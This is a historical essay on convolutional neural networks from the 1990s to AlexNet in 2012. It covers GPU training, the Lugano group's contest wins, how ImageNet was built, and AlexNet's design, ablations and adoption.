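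Some work on convolutional networks continued, mostly on documents. By 1998, researchers had also applied them to face recognition, machine-printed text and handwriting on pen computers. Simard had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. He and his colleagues at Microsoft were interested in faxes and tablet computers.

Simard and colleagues argued that convolutional networks were unpopular with engineers because they were hard to program, and published a simpler method. Their network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and left out several refinements Bell Labs had used. They also invented elastic distortion, which bends each training digit randomly but smoothly to imitate the small tremors of a writer's hand. The network reached 0.4% error on MNIST, the best result known at the time. With only the older kinds of distortion, it reached 0.6%, the same as the best virtual SVM.

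Computer vision researchers paid little attention to neural networks. Attempts to use them on larger and more complex images had gone badly, according to Understanding AI, so a record on digits did not suggest that they would work on photographs. Hand-designed features also work quite well when data and computing power are scarce, as Edward Dixon, who used to design them, noted in Intel's *The Oral History of AI*.

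The unfamiliarity lasted until at least 2011, when LeCun submitted a paper on a convolutional network to a leading vision conference. The network labelled every pixel of a photograph with the type of object it belonged to. He told Mitchell that it matched or beat the best results and ran fifty times faster than its closest rival, but that all three reviews were very negative. Reviewers asked why he wanted the network to learn features that he could design by hand. A machine learning conference accepted the paper instead.

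### Disbelief or hardware

LeCun has attributed the decline to both practical obstacles and researchers' preferences. In his 2019 lecture he listed slow computers, the scarcity of tasks with enough labelled data, the effort of writing software and the reluctance of institutions to share it. In the interview with Mitchell he blamed researchers who favoured methods with easier theory over a method that worked better. Hinton said in the 2012 course lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that computers were too slow and datasets too small. These are recollections by people who spent their careers on neural networks, and both explanations suit them because neither involves a flaw in the method itself.

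For digit recognition, researchers' disbelief in convolutional networks explains the delay better than hardware limits do. The hardware was good enough for a commercial product, and the networks were as accurate as any rival and faster than most, but researchers still moved to other methods. LeCun told the Intel podcast that convolutional networks always held the best MNIST results, with SVMs very close behind.

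Slow computers may have caused some of the disbelief in neural networks. In 1998 an ordinary fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units made 4.5% errors on MNIST, much worse than an SVM. In 2003 Simard and colleagues trained a similar network with 800 hidden units and got 1.6%, without adding distorted copies of the training images. They suggested that their improvements over older results came from a loss function that made training faster and from computers about 30 times as fast, which let them make hundreds of passes through the data. If a similar network could have done as well in 1998, the comparisons of the time made neural networks look worse than they were.

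Bell Labs built fast chips for neural networks, including ANNA, which could run a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, some 500 times faster than the best workstations. But ANNA ran networks that were already trained, so it did not shorten training.

The hardware explanation is much stronger for photographs. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 times the area, and AlexNet's training set had 20 times as many images. Even with the same number and size of filters, LeNet-5 would have taken about 1,300 times as long to train on those photographs, or seven to ten years on the processor of 1998. On the computers of 2003 it would still have taken three to four months, and the network would have had only a thousandth of AlexNet's parameters.

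By then, researchers could have tried smaller tasks, such as recognising a few kinds of object in shrunken photographs. Few did, perhaps because they doubted the methods would work. Around 2003, LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 1998 paper, set out to overcome that doubt, with Canadian funding for workshops and summer schools. LeCun says it took them about ten years. For the first six, nobody had a set of a million labelled photographs to train on.

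## Convolutional networks on graphics processors, 2004 to 2011

Between 2004 and 2011, several small groups learned to run neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), which cut training times by a factor of ten or more. By the end of 2011, convolutional networks trained this way were winning contests, but most computer vision researchers still used other methods. This period therefore helps show whether faster hardware was enough to bring these networks into large-scale use.

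### Why the chips suit neural networks

A convolutional layer multiplies and adds in the same way at every position of the image. The result at one position doesn't depend on the result at any other, so a chip can work on many positions at once.

Nvidia's GeForce GTX 275, a gaming card from 2009, had 30 processors with eight arithmetic units each. The eight units had to carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on different numbers. This severely restricts most programs but not convolution, which needs the same instruction at every position. The restriction let the chip's designers devote less area to control circuits and fast temporary storage, and more to arithmetic.

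Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared this card with an Intel Core i7 processor. The card's peak speed was about 1,011 billion calculations a second, 11 times the processor's, but it could reach that peak only if every unit did a multiplication and a multiply-add together. The card also moved data to and from its own memory at 127 gigabytes a second, six times as fast as the processor. Memory speed matters because the weights of a large network do not fit in a processor's fast temporary storage, so the chip has to keep fetching them from memory.

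The bottleneck was the slow link between the graphics card and the computer's main memory. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on the multiplication and the rest on copying data. They kept all the weights on the card during training and sent over the examples in large batches.

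### Programming a graphics card before and after CUDA

Until 2007, programmers had to express any calculation on a GPU as a drawing operation. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored a network's weights and inputs as two textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects. They then had the GPU draw a rectangle covering the whole screen, with the colour of each pixel giving the weighted sum for one unit and one input.

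Oh and Jung used a fully connected network with 30 units in each hidden layer to find text in 11 by 11 windows of an image. It ran 20 times as fast on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro as on an ordinary processor, even though preparing the textures took almost 90% of the card's time. They used the card only to run the network, not to train it.

Simard, whose simplified convolutional network had set the digit record in 2003, also worked on the first convolutional network on a GPU. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard turned each convolution into a single multiplication of two tables. Their program copied the pixels under each filter position into one row of a table. For a 5 by 5 filter on a 28 by 28 image, this gives 576 rows of 25 numbers. Most pixels appear many times, but the chip can read the table in order instead of jumping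 around in memory.

The new layout and a standard mathematics library made character recognition 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor. A graphics card made it 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. If both figures have the same baseline, the card was only about a third faster than good processor code, a small gain for the effort of writing a neural network as a graphics program.

Nvidia released the first version of CUDA in 2007. It let programmers write code for graphics cards in a language much like C, which most of them already knew. A programmer writes one function and chooses how many copies to run. Each copy uses its own number to find the data it should handle, such as one position in a feature map. Writing fast code still required knowledge of the chip, and CUDA ran only on Nvidia hardware.

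### Larger networks

Raina and colleagues at Stanford used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Recent examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and the group wanted 100 million. For a layer with 45 million parameters, a graphics card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor took more than a day. Although these networks were not convolutional, the group also timed convolution by itself and found it more than 100 times as fast on the card.

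Strigl and colleagues wrote a CUDA library for convolutional networks of any design. They noted that several parallel versions of support vector machines already existed for both kinds of chip, but that similar work on convolutional networks was missing. The unpopularity of neural networks had probably delayed the software as well as the research.

Many researchers then believed that backpropagation could train a network with many layers only after unsupervised learning had set its initial weights. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, showed that it could do so without that step. They worked with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. Their largest network was fully connected, with five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, about 200 times as many as LeNet-5. They trained it on MNIST digits, distorting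 the images anew before each pass so that the network rarely received the same one twice.

After 114.5 hours of training on one graphics card, this network made 35 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The best earlier result was 39 mistakes, so the improvement could be chance. The important result was that such a plain network could match the record. The card was 40 times as fast as a conventional processor, on which the same training would have taken about half a year.

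Cireşan and colleagues did nearly the reverse of Karpathy's experiment, which kept the 1989 network small and changed the training methods. They used plain gradient descent, an S-shaped activation function and the distortions Simard published in 2003, and changed mainly the size of the network and the length of training. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. This is convincing for digits, where distortion provides an almost endless supply of realistic examples, but less so for photographs, because distorting a picture of one car cannot produce a picture of a different model.

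The next year the group moved to convolutional networks. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues wrote that earlier GPU programs had either fixed the network's design in advance or relied on general-purpose libraries. Their new program let them change the number of layers, the number of feature maps and the filter size. They also replaced the averaging in LeNet-5 with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block.

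*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the same paper, reports tests of the program on three kinds of image. The largest network had 300 feature maps in its first convolutional layer and 500 in its second, compared with 6 and 16 in LeNet-5. It learned to recognise photographs of toys from the NORB dataset. One pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on a CPU, and five passes were enough to train the network. Its average error over 100 runs was 2.53%, against a previous best of 2.87%.

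| Work | Task | Network | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Finding text in images | Fully connected, 30 units per hidden layer | ATI Radeon 9700 Pro | 20, running only |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Reading characters | Convolutional | A card programmed through graphics commands | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Learning from unlabelled image patches | Deep belief network, layers of up to 45 million weights | GTX 280 | 13 to 73 |
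| Strigl and colleagues, 2010 | Speed tests | LeNet-5 and Simard's 2003 design | GTX 275 | 2 to 24 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Reading digits | Fully connected, 1.3 to 12.1 million weights | GTX 280 | 40 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | Digits, toys, small photographs | Convolutional, up to 500 maps per layer | GTX 480 and GTX 580 | 10 to 60 |

The speed-ups are not strictly comparable, because each group compared against its own CPU code. A factor of 60 far exceeds the elevenfold difference in peak speed between the two chips that Strigl and colleagues used. Some of that speed-up probably comes from CPU code that used only part of the chip's capacity. In several of these studies, the speed-up also grew with network size, so graphics cards helped most with the networks that had been hardest to train.

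### The contests of 2011 and 2012

The Lugano group's best-known win was in a contest to recognise German traffic signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built the dataset from ten hours of video taken from a car, as they described in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). The dataset contained 51,840 images of 43 types of sign, some only 15 pixels wide and some blurred or badly lit. More than 20 teams entered the online stage with a wide range of methods, including support vector machines. The final took place at a neural network conference in San Jose in August 2011.

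Cireşan, Meier and Masci had won the online stage with 98.98% of signs correct. For the final result, the group resized every sign to 48 by 48 pixels and averaged the answers of 25 convolutional networks. Some networks trained on the original images and others on copies with adjusted contrast. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that training all 25 took 37 hours on four graphics cards.

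| Entry | Signs misread |
|---|---|
| Lugano group, 25 convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| People, on average | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 1.69% |
| Random forest, the best entry without a neural network | 3.86% |

To measure human accuracy, the organisers showed about 400 images to each of 32 people, who could also see enlarged and brightened copies. The networks made fewer than half as many errors, but the comparison is less secure than it looks. The 12,630 test images showed only about 420 physical signs, with 30 images of each, so one badly lit sign could cause many errors at once. The organisers had also cut the signs out of the video beforehand, so no program had to find a sign in a street scene.

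Schmidhuber's history lists three other contests that the group's networks won: reading Chinese handwriting in May 2011, tracing the outlines of neurons in microscope images in March 2012, and finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue in September 2012. They made 26% fewer errors than the runner-up in the neuron contest and 9% fewer in the cancer contest.

### Why most vision researchers did not switch

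These results did not start a rush to convolutional networks in 2011, which suggests that something besides suitable hardware was still missing. One reason may be that the images were small. MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide, and the group shrank its photographs of toys from 108 pixels to 48 to speed up training. In 2009 researchers still did not know whether convolutional networks could classify objects in high-resolution photographs.

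The group's work on Chinese characters shows how much image size affected training time. One network trained on about 939,000 characters of 48 by 48 pixels, and each pass took 3.4 hours on one card. If training time grows in proportion to the total number of pixels, the same network would have needed about five days for one pass through 1.2 million photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Dozens of passes would have taken months, unless the group had redesigned the network to skip some positions or split the work across several cards. Training on large photographs was therefore possible in 2011 but not easy.

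The group's Chinese character dataset had only slightly fewer images than AlexNet's training set, which also weakens the idea that the group's datasets were too small. But the datasets were specialised. Every copy of a given traffic sign has the same design, characters are flat shapes on a plain background, and the NORB training images showed only five toys of each type. Success on such tasks was also less surprising because convolutional networks had been reading cheques since the 1990s.

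CIFAR-10 was the only one of the 2011 datasets that resembled general photographs. It consists of colour pictures, 32 pixels wide, of ten kinds of object such as birds, cats and trucks, with 5,000 training images of each. The group's 2011 network misclassified 19.51% of the test images, against a previous best of 20.40%. The same year, Coates and Ng reached 18.50% using sparse coding, a different technique. These results gave vision researchers in 2011 little reason to think that convolutional networks were the best method for photographs.

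More computing power did not help the group much on CIFAR-10. Raising the number of feature maps in each layer from 100 to 300 lowered the error from 20.3% to 19.5%, and 400 maps did no better. Shifting the training images by up to 5% lowered the error far more, from 28.9% to 20.3%. The network was probably limited by a lack of varied examples, or of methods against overfitting, rather than by speed.

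The evidence on photographs became strong only in February 2012, when Cireşan and colleagues reported that averaging eight networks gave an error of 11.21% on CIFAR-10, 39% lower than Coates and Ng's result. They presented the work at a leading computer vision conference that summer, a few months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

Most of the earlier wins came at meetings on neural networks, document analysis and medical imaging, which many vision researchers did not follow. Malik had said that only a win on the datasets vision researchers used would persuade him, and those did not include traffic signs. The audience probably mattered less than the lack of a clear result on photographs, because the group's own papers had no such result until 2012. Still, LeCun's trouble with reviewers in 2011 suggests that some vision researchers would have resisted even good evidence.

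### Who came first

Schmidhuber argues that histories of AI give AlexNet too much of the credit. He calls the Lugano networks DanNet, after Dan Cireşan, and describes them as the first pure deep convolutional networks to win computer vision contests. He points out that they won four contests in a row before AlexNet, which he calls "similar", and were the first to beat people at visual recognition in an international contest. He presents later networks, such as the 2014 ImageNet entry VGG, as extensions of DanNet.

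Schmidhuber also quotes an objection to his writing such histories, "you are part of history not a historian", and replies that he has a duty to record what he knows. An outside account, Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU*, supports part of his claim. Raschka writes that people usually name AlexNet but that Cireşan's group in Lugano published a year earlier. He traces GPU training of convolutional networks back further, to Chellapilla and colleagues in 2006. Schmidhuber accepts that the 2006 work came first and says that his group's networks were much deeper and faster.

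The dates support Schmidhuber's claim that his group was first to show that GPU-trained convolutional networks could win contests. The main reply to him is that reading signs and characters did not settle whether these networks could recognise ordinary objects in ordinary photographs, the problem most vision researchers cared about. His 2014 survey described the 2011 results as rivalling people in "important limited visual domains". The group's CIFAR-10 result of 2012 was a large step towards recognising ordinary objects. The group had the means to attempt more, since it owned four gaming cards by January 2011, twice as many as AlexNet used, and ImageNet had been available since 2009.

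## AlexNet in 2012

The Lugano group had shown that convolutional networks could beat other methods on signs, characters and tiny colour pictures. In the autumn of 2012, AlexNet did the same on ImageNet, the test that most vision researchers cared about. ImageNet was a large collection of ordinary photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton University had spent several years assembling.

### Building ImageNet

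Li wanted pictures for every noun in English. Her group started from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to collect 500 to 1,000 images for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries.

They sent each entry's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand images, so they also searched for longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images per entry. Only about one in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them all.

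In *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei Li and Deng (2017) give the calculation that ruled out student labellers. With 40,000 entries, 10,000 candidate images for each, three checks per image and two checks a second, the job would take one person 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. They also considered having a program help with the labelling, but decided that a machine-made dataset could only be as good as the best programs of its time. About 49,000 people in 167 countries did the work through Amazon Mechanical Turk between 2007 and 2010.

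Several workers judged each image, because some made mistakes and some ignored the instructions. Harder categories needed more votes, so the group first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category to estimate how reliable a given tally was. Two yes votes with no objections meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the chance that it belonged to the category passed a fixed threshold. When other people checked 80 of the categories, they found 99.7% of the images correctly labelled.

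Deng and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009 with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and it grew to 14 or 15 million in about 22,000 categories over the next few years. TinyImages, from 2008, was larger, with 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels wide, and Deng's group estimated that between 10% and 25% of them were clean. ImageNet's photographs averaged about 400 by 350 pixels. So researchers had lacked pictures that were both correctly labelled and large enough to show detail.

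### What the contest measured

In 2010 the group started a yearly contest on part of ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used it to label at least 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The organisers later published the labels for 2010 but not for the following years, so AlexNet's creators ran most of their experiments on the 2010 photographs.

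A program gives every category a score for each photograph. The top-1 error is the share of test photographs whose highest-scoring category is wrong. The top-5 error is the share whose correct category is not among the five highest-scoring ones. The organisers preferred top-5 because each photograph has only one official label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program that ranks "apple" first has not really made a mistake, and five guesses leave room for both. Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5%.

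The task is hard even for people, partly because 120 of the 1,000 categories have been dog breeds since 2012. Karpathy later tried it and got a top-5 error of 5.1%.

The winners of the first two ImageNet contests used hand-designed features, mostly descriptions of the edges in small patches of the image, and trained only the last stage, a simple classifier such as a support vector machine. Their top-5 error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

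### The network

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a Computer History Museum essay, describes how the project began. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students in Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and saw ImageNet as a chance to test this. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for convolutional networks and used it on CIFAR-10. He extended the code to run on several graphics cards and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

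AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The parameter counts below follow from the filter sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues gave.

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters, 11 by 11 | 96 maps, 55 by 55 | 35,000 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters, 5 by 5 | 256 maps, 27 by 27 | 307,000 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters, 3 by 3 | 384 maps, 13 by 13 | 885,000 |
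| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters, 3 by 3 | 384 maps, 13 by 13 | 664,000 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters, 3 by 3 | 256 maps, 13 by 13 | 443,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 4,096 numbers | 37.8 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 4,096 numbers | 16.8 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | 1 score per category | 4.1 million |

The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. The first layer's filters move four pixels at a time, so its output maps are smaller than the image. Max-pooling after the first, second and fifth layers shrinks the maps further, until the last ones are 6 by 6. A softmax turns the network's 1,000 final scores into probabilities.

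The convolutional layers contain fewer than 4% of AlexNet's 60 million parameters. But they reuse each weight at many positions, so they account for about 90% of the network's 630 million connections and therefore most of its arithmetic.

Training took 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs, in batches of 128. It ran for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, or about 230 photographs a second. Krizhevsky and colleagues cut the size of the weight changes to a tenth by hand whenever the error stopped falling, which happened three times. The computer's main processor loaded and prepared later batches while the cards worked on the current one, so they did not have to wait for data.

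### Why the network was split across two cards

Each GTX 580 had 3 GB of memory. According to the slides Krizhevsky and colleagues showed at the contest workshop, training used about 2 GB on each of the two cards, so the whole network would not have fitted on one card.

AlexNet split each layer's filters evenly between two graphics cards. Moving data between cards takes time, so the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Filters in the third convolutional layer took input from all the second layer's feature maps, while those in the second, fourth and fifth used only the maps on their own card. The cards could read each other's memory directly, without the transfer through the computer's main memory that had slowed earlier work on graphics cards.

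The split affected what the network learned. The first-layer filters on one card became mostly insensitive to colour, while those on the other became mostly specific to colour. This happened in every run, whatever the starting weights.

### Results

Krizhevsky and colleagues reported error rates on two sets of photographs, and their results for the 2012 contest came from averaging the predictions of several networks.

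| Photographs | System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 test set | Contest winner, six models averaged | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| 2010 test set | Best published result before AlexNet | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| 2010 test set | AlexNet, one network | 37.5% | 17.0% |
| 2012 validation set | AlexNet, one network | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| 2012 test set | Five AlexNets averaged | Not available | 16.4% |
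| 2012 test set | Seven networks averaged, two with extra training data | Not available | 15.3% |
| 2012 test set | Runner-up, several classifiers averaged | Not available | 26.2% |

An abstract on the conference's website gives top-1 and top-5 error rates of 39.7% and 18.9% on the 2010 test set. Krizhevsky and colleagues probably wrote it before the network was finished, since it also lists 500,000 units instead of the 650,000 in the paper.

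The winning 15.3% error came from averaging seven networks, not from the single network that trained for five to six days. Two of the seven had an extra convolutional layer and had first trained on all 15 million images in ImageNet's autumn 2011 release. The fairest comparison with the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, is 16.4% against 26.2%, because both entries averaged several models and neither used outside data. Chance can't explain this ten-point gap. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test photographs many times and found that each figure was uncertain by about half a point at most.

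The third and fourth teams had error rates of 27.0% and 27.1%, also with hand-designed features. None of them beat the 2011 winner, although the contest's categories had changed a little since then. The older methods seem to have stopped improving by 2012, which made AlexNet's result more striking.

### Rectified linear units

Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the unusual features of their architecture by importance and put ReLU first. Neural networks had mostly used S-shaped activation functions such as tanh, which flattens out near −1 and +1. These functions weaken the error signal where they are flat. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so backpropagation passes back only about 1% of the signal and the unit's weights barely change. A ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), avoids this because its slope is 1 for all positive inputs.

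Krizhevsky and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh by training a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With ReLUs, the network reached 25% training error six times faster. The speedup varies with the architecture, but if it were also sixfold for AlexNet, one training run with tanh would have taken about a month. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older activation functions. This also fits Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network, where ReLU alone made little difference, since that network trained in 90 seconds and had little to gain from learning faster.

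A ReLU whose input is negative for every example always outputs zero, and because its slope is also zero, it never learns. To avoid this, the group set many of the starting biases to 1 so that most units began with positive inputs.

Fukushima had used rectified units in 1969, and in 2010 Vinod Nair and Hinton showed that these units improved restricted Boltzmann machines, the building blocks of the deep belief networks that Raina's group had trained on graphics cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues took the method from Nair and Hinton's paper.

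### Dropout

AlexNet had 60 million parameters, far more than its labels could determine. Specifying one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits. Without countermeasures, the network would have overfit.

Hinton, Srivastava, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Salakhutdinov introduced dropout in July 2012, a few months before the contest, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. For each training example, the program sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability one half, and backpropagation doesn't change the weights of the units that are switched off. Since any other unit may be off, each unit has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units.

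AlexNet uses dropout in its first two fully connected layers, which have 8,192 units in total, so training samples from 2 to the power of 8,192 possible networks that share the same weights. At test time the program uses all the units and halves their outputs, because twice as many are active as in training. This roughly averages the predictions of all those networks. The result is exactly their geometric mean for a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, and an approximation for deeper networks.

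Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks was already a standard way to reduce errors, but training dozens of networks took too long when each one needed days. Dropout approximated this averaging within a single network and only roughly doubled the number of training steps.

The AlexNet paper gives no error rate without dropout, so the evidence for dropout on photographs comes from the July paper. On the 2010 test set, a Toronto network with dropout had a top-1 error of 42.4%, and one without it had 48.6%. The network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because it overfitted badly with them. The 6.2-point difference therefore measures the combined effect of dropout and the extra layers it made usable. The comparison also slightly favours dropout, because Hinton and colleagues had chosen the architecture that worked best with it.

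A deep convolutional network with ReLUs, trained on a GTX 580 with 1.3 million photographs, had an error rate of 48.6%, slightly worse than the 45.7% of the best hand-designed system. With a large dataset, a fast graphics card and an efficient program, the Toronto group had reached about the level of the older methods, which would probably not have persuaded anyone to switch.

Dropout also helped on smaller tasks such as MNIST, where using it in the hidden layers cut an ordinary fully connected network's errors from 160 to about 130. Also dropping a fifth of the input pixels cut them to about 110. Dropout helped much less in convolutional layers, where weight sharing already limits overfitting.

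### The other components and their measured effects

The group also used data augmentation to reduce overfitting. The program cut a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels from each 256 by 256 photograph and flipped half of the patches left to right. A patch could have 32 positions in each direction and two orientations, so one photograph yielded 2,048 different but very similar examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no error rate without this step, but said that they would have had to use a much smaller network if they had left it out. The program also shifted the colours of each photograph slightly, to imitate changes in the lighting.

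Local response normalisation reduces a unit's output when units at the same position in neighbouring maps are also strongly active:

normalised output = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

Here a is the unit's output, and S is the sum of the squared outputs at the same position in five adjacent maps, including the unit's own. This normalization was a variant of a method that LeCun's group had published in 2009.

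Earlier networks had usually divided each map into separate blocks for max-pooling. AlexNet used 3-by-3-pixel blocks spaced two pixels apart, so neighbouring blocks overlapped.

The group measured most of these components by training a network without them, or with a simpler version.

| Component | Compared with | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second card | Half as many filters in most convolutional layers, on one card | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
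| Ten patches averaged at test time | One prediction per photograph | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Local response normalisation | None | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Colour shifts | None | Over 1 point | Not given |
| Overlapping pooling | Blocks that do not overlap | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Any one middle convolutional layer | Network without that layer | About 2 points | Not given |

The second card helped by allowing the group to use more filters, so the 1.7-point gain measures the benefit of a larger network. It understates that benefit because the smaller network kept all its filters in the last convolutional layer and all its fully connected units.

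The gains in the top five rows add up to about 6 points of top-1 error. AlexNet led the best older system by 8.2 points, so a network without any of the five might still have led by about two points, assuming the gains simply add, which they seldom do exactly. Reducing the depth by one convolutional layer raised the error more than any other change in the table, even though no convolutional layer has more than 1.5% of the parameters.

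The AlexNet paper gives no such figures for ReLU, dropout or random patches, the three methods the group considered essential. Each run took five to six days, so a full set of comparisons would have been slow. By the time of *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016), a single newer gaming card could train a close copy of AlexNet in 24 hours on photographs shrunk to about 128 pixels, which made it practical to test many components one at a time.

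### What had changed since LeNet-5

*Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) describes AlexNet's architecture as the same as LeNet-5's but much bigger. This is a fair summary, but there were other differences. AlexNet used ReLUs instead of S-shaped activation functions, max-pooling instead of averaging, and a softmax instead of hand-drawn character patterns. It also stacked three convolutional layers in a row with no pooling between them. The difference in depth was larger than the usual counts of seven layers for LeNet-5 and eight for AlexNet suggest, because LeNet-5's count includes two averaging layers while AlexNet's leaves out pooling layers. Counted the same way as AlexNet, LeNet-5 has five layers.

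The differences in scale are far greater.

| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one input image | 1,024 | 150,528 | 147 |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 |
| Multiply-adds per image | About 400,000 | About 630 million | About 1,600 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 |
| Passes through the images | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Training time | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 6 days | About 2 |

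Training AlexNet took about 140,000 times as much calculation as training LeNet-5 (the product of the rows for arithmetic, images and passes) and roughly twice as long.

Almost everything in AlexNet was at least two years old. Convolution, backpropagation, shifted training images and momentum, which smooths the weight changes from step to step, all dated from the 1980s or earlier, and the Lugano group had already combined max-pooling with training on graphics cards. Dropout was the newest part. Overlapping pooling, the colour shifts and the form of normalisation were small refinements. Splitting the network across two cards was a clever way around a memory limit, but larger cards later made it unnecessary for a network of this size.

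But the effects of size and methods are hard to separate. ReLU made the large network quick enough to train, and dropout stopped it from memorising the photographs. Without them, a network with a thousand times as many parameters might have been slow to train and useless.

### How quickly other researchers switched

Krizhevsky presented the result at a computer vision conference in Florence in October 2012. Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers were not convinced, while LeCun, who was there, called it a turning point. Malik, who was also there, wrote in Communications of the ACM that everyone was impressed but argued about how general the result was. They wondered whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether the network would help with harder tasks, such as finding every object in a scene.

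Within about two years, researchers had improved on AlexNet and applied it to other datasets and tasks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found variants that did better than AlexNet on ImageNet. They also kept the trained layers, retrained only the final classifier on the much smaller Caltech 101 and Caltech 256 datasets, and beat the best previous results on both. Girshick, Malik and others adapted AlexNet to locate objects and achieved the best results on PASCAL VOC, the standard test for that task.

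The ImageNet contest drew 21 teams in its first three years combined and 24 in 2013 alone, when the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 all the leading teams did. Researchers therefore took one or two years to adopt these networks once there was a convincing result on photographs, after 23 years without one.

The group had released Krizhevsky's convolution code, cuda-convnet, by the time of the dropout paper, which helped because others did not have to write their own. In the 1990s, outsiders had to write theirs because Bell Labs did not release its Lisp software.

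AlexNet's complete 2012 source code became public only on 20 March 2025. Hsu had contacted Krizhevsky in 2020, but Google owned the code because it had bought the three creators' company, and the negotiations took five years. Google's staff helped to identify the right version among many, and many of the programs called "AlexNet" online are recreations from the published paper. The source folder is only about 200 KB and contains CUDA, Python and a little C++, according to *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all, released in source code*. Historians can now check the paper's description against the original code. Its small size suggests that the amount of programming did not keep others from building such a network, though few people could write fast CUDA code in 2012.

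### The creators' own explanations of the wait

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They explained that the network's size was limited by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to spend training it.

The prediction was right about faster cards but not about the need for bigger datasets. By 2015 the error of the best networks had fallen by another factor of three. The contest's training photographs stayed the same from 2012 on, yet the winning top-5 error without outside data fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014. Most of that improvement came from faster cards, deeper networks and new designs. Extra data had given only a modest gain in 2012, when training first on 15 million images, with one more layer, lowered a single network's error from 18.2% to 16.6%.

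When Communications of the ACM reprinted the paper in 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added a prologue and an epilogue about the delay. They recalled that networks with many layers had proved very hard to train in the 1980s, and that many researchers wrongly concluded that training them from random weights was too difficult. They wrote that deep networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The epilogue goes further and calls ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

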